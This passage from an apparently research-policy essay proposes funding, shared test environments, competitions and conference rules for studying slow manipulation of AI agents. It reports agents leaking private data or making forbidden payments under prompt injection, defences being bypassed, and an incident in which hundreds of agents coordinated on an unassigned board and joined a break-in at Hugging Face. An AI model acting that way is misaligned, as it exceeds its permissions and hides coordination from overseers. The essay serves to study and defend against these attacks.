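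This advice is hard to follow for long-horizon manipulation, because so few people work on it. A sensible compromise would be to recruit people who work on the closest subjects, such as memory poisoning, multi-turn jailbreaks and fraud investigation.

None of these studies covers AI security, and the NIH price probably does not transfer to it. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment and years of training, while a jailbreak researcher can download another model in an afternoon. The field moved from image classifiers to language models within a few years, but many researchers kept the gradient methods they knew, which fits the finding that people prefer work close to what they have done before. Moving to long-horizon manipulation should take more effort than changing models, because the experiments are much harder to set up. Grants also have less influence on researchers employed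 by AI companies.

Funders could measure their effect by choosing at random among proposals that reviewers rate about equally, then comparing what the funded and unfunded applicants publish. They should also set an end date for each priority. DARPA's GARD programme, announced in 2019, helped pay for IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. That was a reasonable investment when image attacks dominated the field, but free tools may also have made it easier to keep studying models in isolation.

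### Shared test environments

A funder can also pay for tools that make a neglected subject cheaper to study. For slow attacks, the tool would be a simulated company with email, customers and accounts that researchers can inspect, where agents do ordinary work for months.

Research teams could save a lot of computing by sharing the sessions they run without an attack. A precise study of one slow attack might need 17,500 sessions with the attack and another 17,500 without it, to show how the agents normally behave. Ten teams working separately would need 350,000 sessions in total. If they shared one set of normal sessions, they would need 192,500, or 45% fewer. To do this, they would all have to use the same version of the model and the same starting conditions.

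Baek and colleagues recommend saving snapshots of the environment so that others can replay an experiment, and keeping old versions of the tasks when the test suite changes. They also want tests to measure how long an attack persists, how far it spreads and how often a defence raises a false alarm. One of the 13 open questions they list is how to remove a false belief from an agent's memory without deleting useful things it has learned. A shared environment would be a good place to study this, because researchers would know exactly which memories the attacker had planted.

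A popular benchmark risks creating a new cluster. If the simulated company mainly handles invoices, researchers may publish 50 papers on forged invoices and none on hospital agents. The environment's maintainers could add new settings every year, keep some of them hidden, and publish a count of which attacks people have tested. They should also retire a task once researchers stop learning anything new from it.

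### Competitions

Competitions can produce attacks faster than grants. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest with support from the UK AI Security Institute. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks on agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attacks (about 3%) made an agent break its rules, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. The organisers turned the most effective attacks into a benchmark, and nearly all the agents they tested broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

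The contest showed that prize money can quickly attract a lot of effort, but that effort went into the kind of attack on agents that was already the most studied. The number of attacks also overstates their variety, because people could resubmit a prompt with small changes and an attack that worked on one model often worked on others.

A contest on slow manipulation would need different rules. Each contestant might plant three documents and then wait while an agent did 50 sessions of ordinary work for a simulated company. Contestants would not see the agent's replies. They would score only if the company lost money, with extra points for a method that nobody else had used. The organisers could run 350 different attacks once each with the computing power needed to measure one attack precisely. Those runs would show which ideas can work, and researchers could then measure how reliable the best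 ones are.

### Conference rules

Conferences can change what researchers submit without spending much, for example through rules like USENIX's relevance rule for 2027. Since 2025, USENIX's security conference has also expected authors to share their code and data by default, which makes replication easier but doesn't give anyone a reason to do it. Reserving some places for replications would give researchers a reason, and results like those from the repeat of MINJA, which were much weaker than the original's, show why replications are worth publishing.

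A rule on threat models could require authors to state what access the attacker needs, how much labour and money the attack takes, and which parts of a real system the experiment left out. Requiring them to test on a complete commercial system would be too strict, because it would exclude most university laboratories and favour authors who work for the vendor.

Long studies would benefit from registered reports, in which a journal or conference reviews the plan and agrees to publish the results whatever they are. Researchers could then spend a year on an experiment without worrying that the attack might fail or the model go out of date. In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Part of the difference may come from which questions researchers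 choose to register, but the format leaves room for negative results.

Conferences could also require defence papers to include attacks designed to bypass the defence. Wang and colleagues tested checks on an agent's tools, such as spending caps and lists of forbidden actions, and harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions (4%) across the five models. When they altered the replications to get past the checks, harm occurred in 98 of 352 sessions (28%). The comparison is rough because they altered fewer than half of the replications with defences. Tracking where data came from worked much better, with harm in none of 141 ordinary sessions and 3 of 62 altered ones.

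Defence papers are already scarcer than attack papers at security conferences, and this rule would make them even harder to write. To avoid discouraging them further, a conference could accept a defence that stops most attacks, rather than all, if the paper states the defence's drawbacks.

### Access and legal protection

Outside researchers can lose their accounts or face legal threats for attacking a commercial model, even if they intend to report what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI companies should promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules, and accept reports of a wider range of flaws than most bug bounties cover. Such a promise should not protect experiments that reach other people's computers without the owners' consent.

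Safety filters can block research as well. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's filter returned empty replies in 30 of the 108 replications, and a set-up error removed another 15. In the remaining 63 replications, the model caused harm in 12% of sessions with the hazard. If the filter removed the most dangerous cases, this figure understates how often the model itself causes harm, though the filter might also protect ordinary users. Giving approved researchers accounts without the filter would let them measure the model and the filter separately.

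To study slow manipulation, researchers need access to records more than permission to attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the research organisation METR read the agents' messages and transcripts. It found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had assigned them, and that 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

Without those systems, Wang and colleagues could recreate only the start of the coordination. They gave 35 of 70 agents a task that was impossible without a missing key, and 11 of the 35 asked for help on a shared message board. When the configuration listed a read-only site instead of the board, none of the 70 agents posted. These results are useful evidence about how the coordination started, but no offline experiment could have shown what the real agents did next.

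Companies could offer similar access to the memories and logs of agents in ordinary use, with personal details removed. Researchers might then find out whether slow manipulation is already happening, which would narrow the range for H more than another simulation would. Companies have little incentive to offer this access, so funders may have to pay for it or regulators may have to require it.

### Publishing on attacks that few people defend against

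Research on a neglected attack may help attackers more than another paper on a familiar one would, because defenders have had less time to prepare. The risk varies by project. A criminal learns little from a replication in which an agent accidentally deletes a shared database, but could use a tested method for planting a false memory that lasts for months.

The organisers of a shared test environment can limit this risk by releasing the simulated company to everyone but sharing the best attacks on it only with people who need them to test products. Funders can also choose which work to support first, and tools that find a false memory, trace what it influenced and remove it would be a good place to start. Few safeguards do this now, and the tools would help a company whether an attacker or an ordinary mistake had created the memory.
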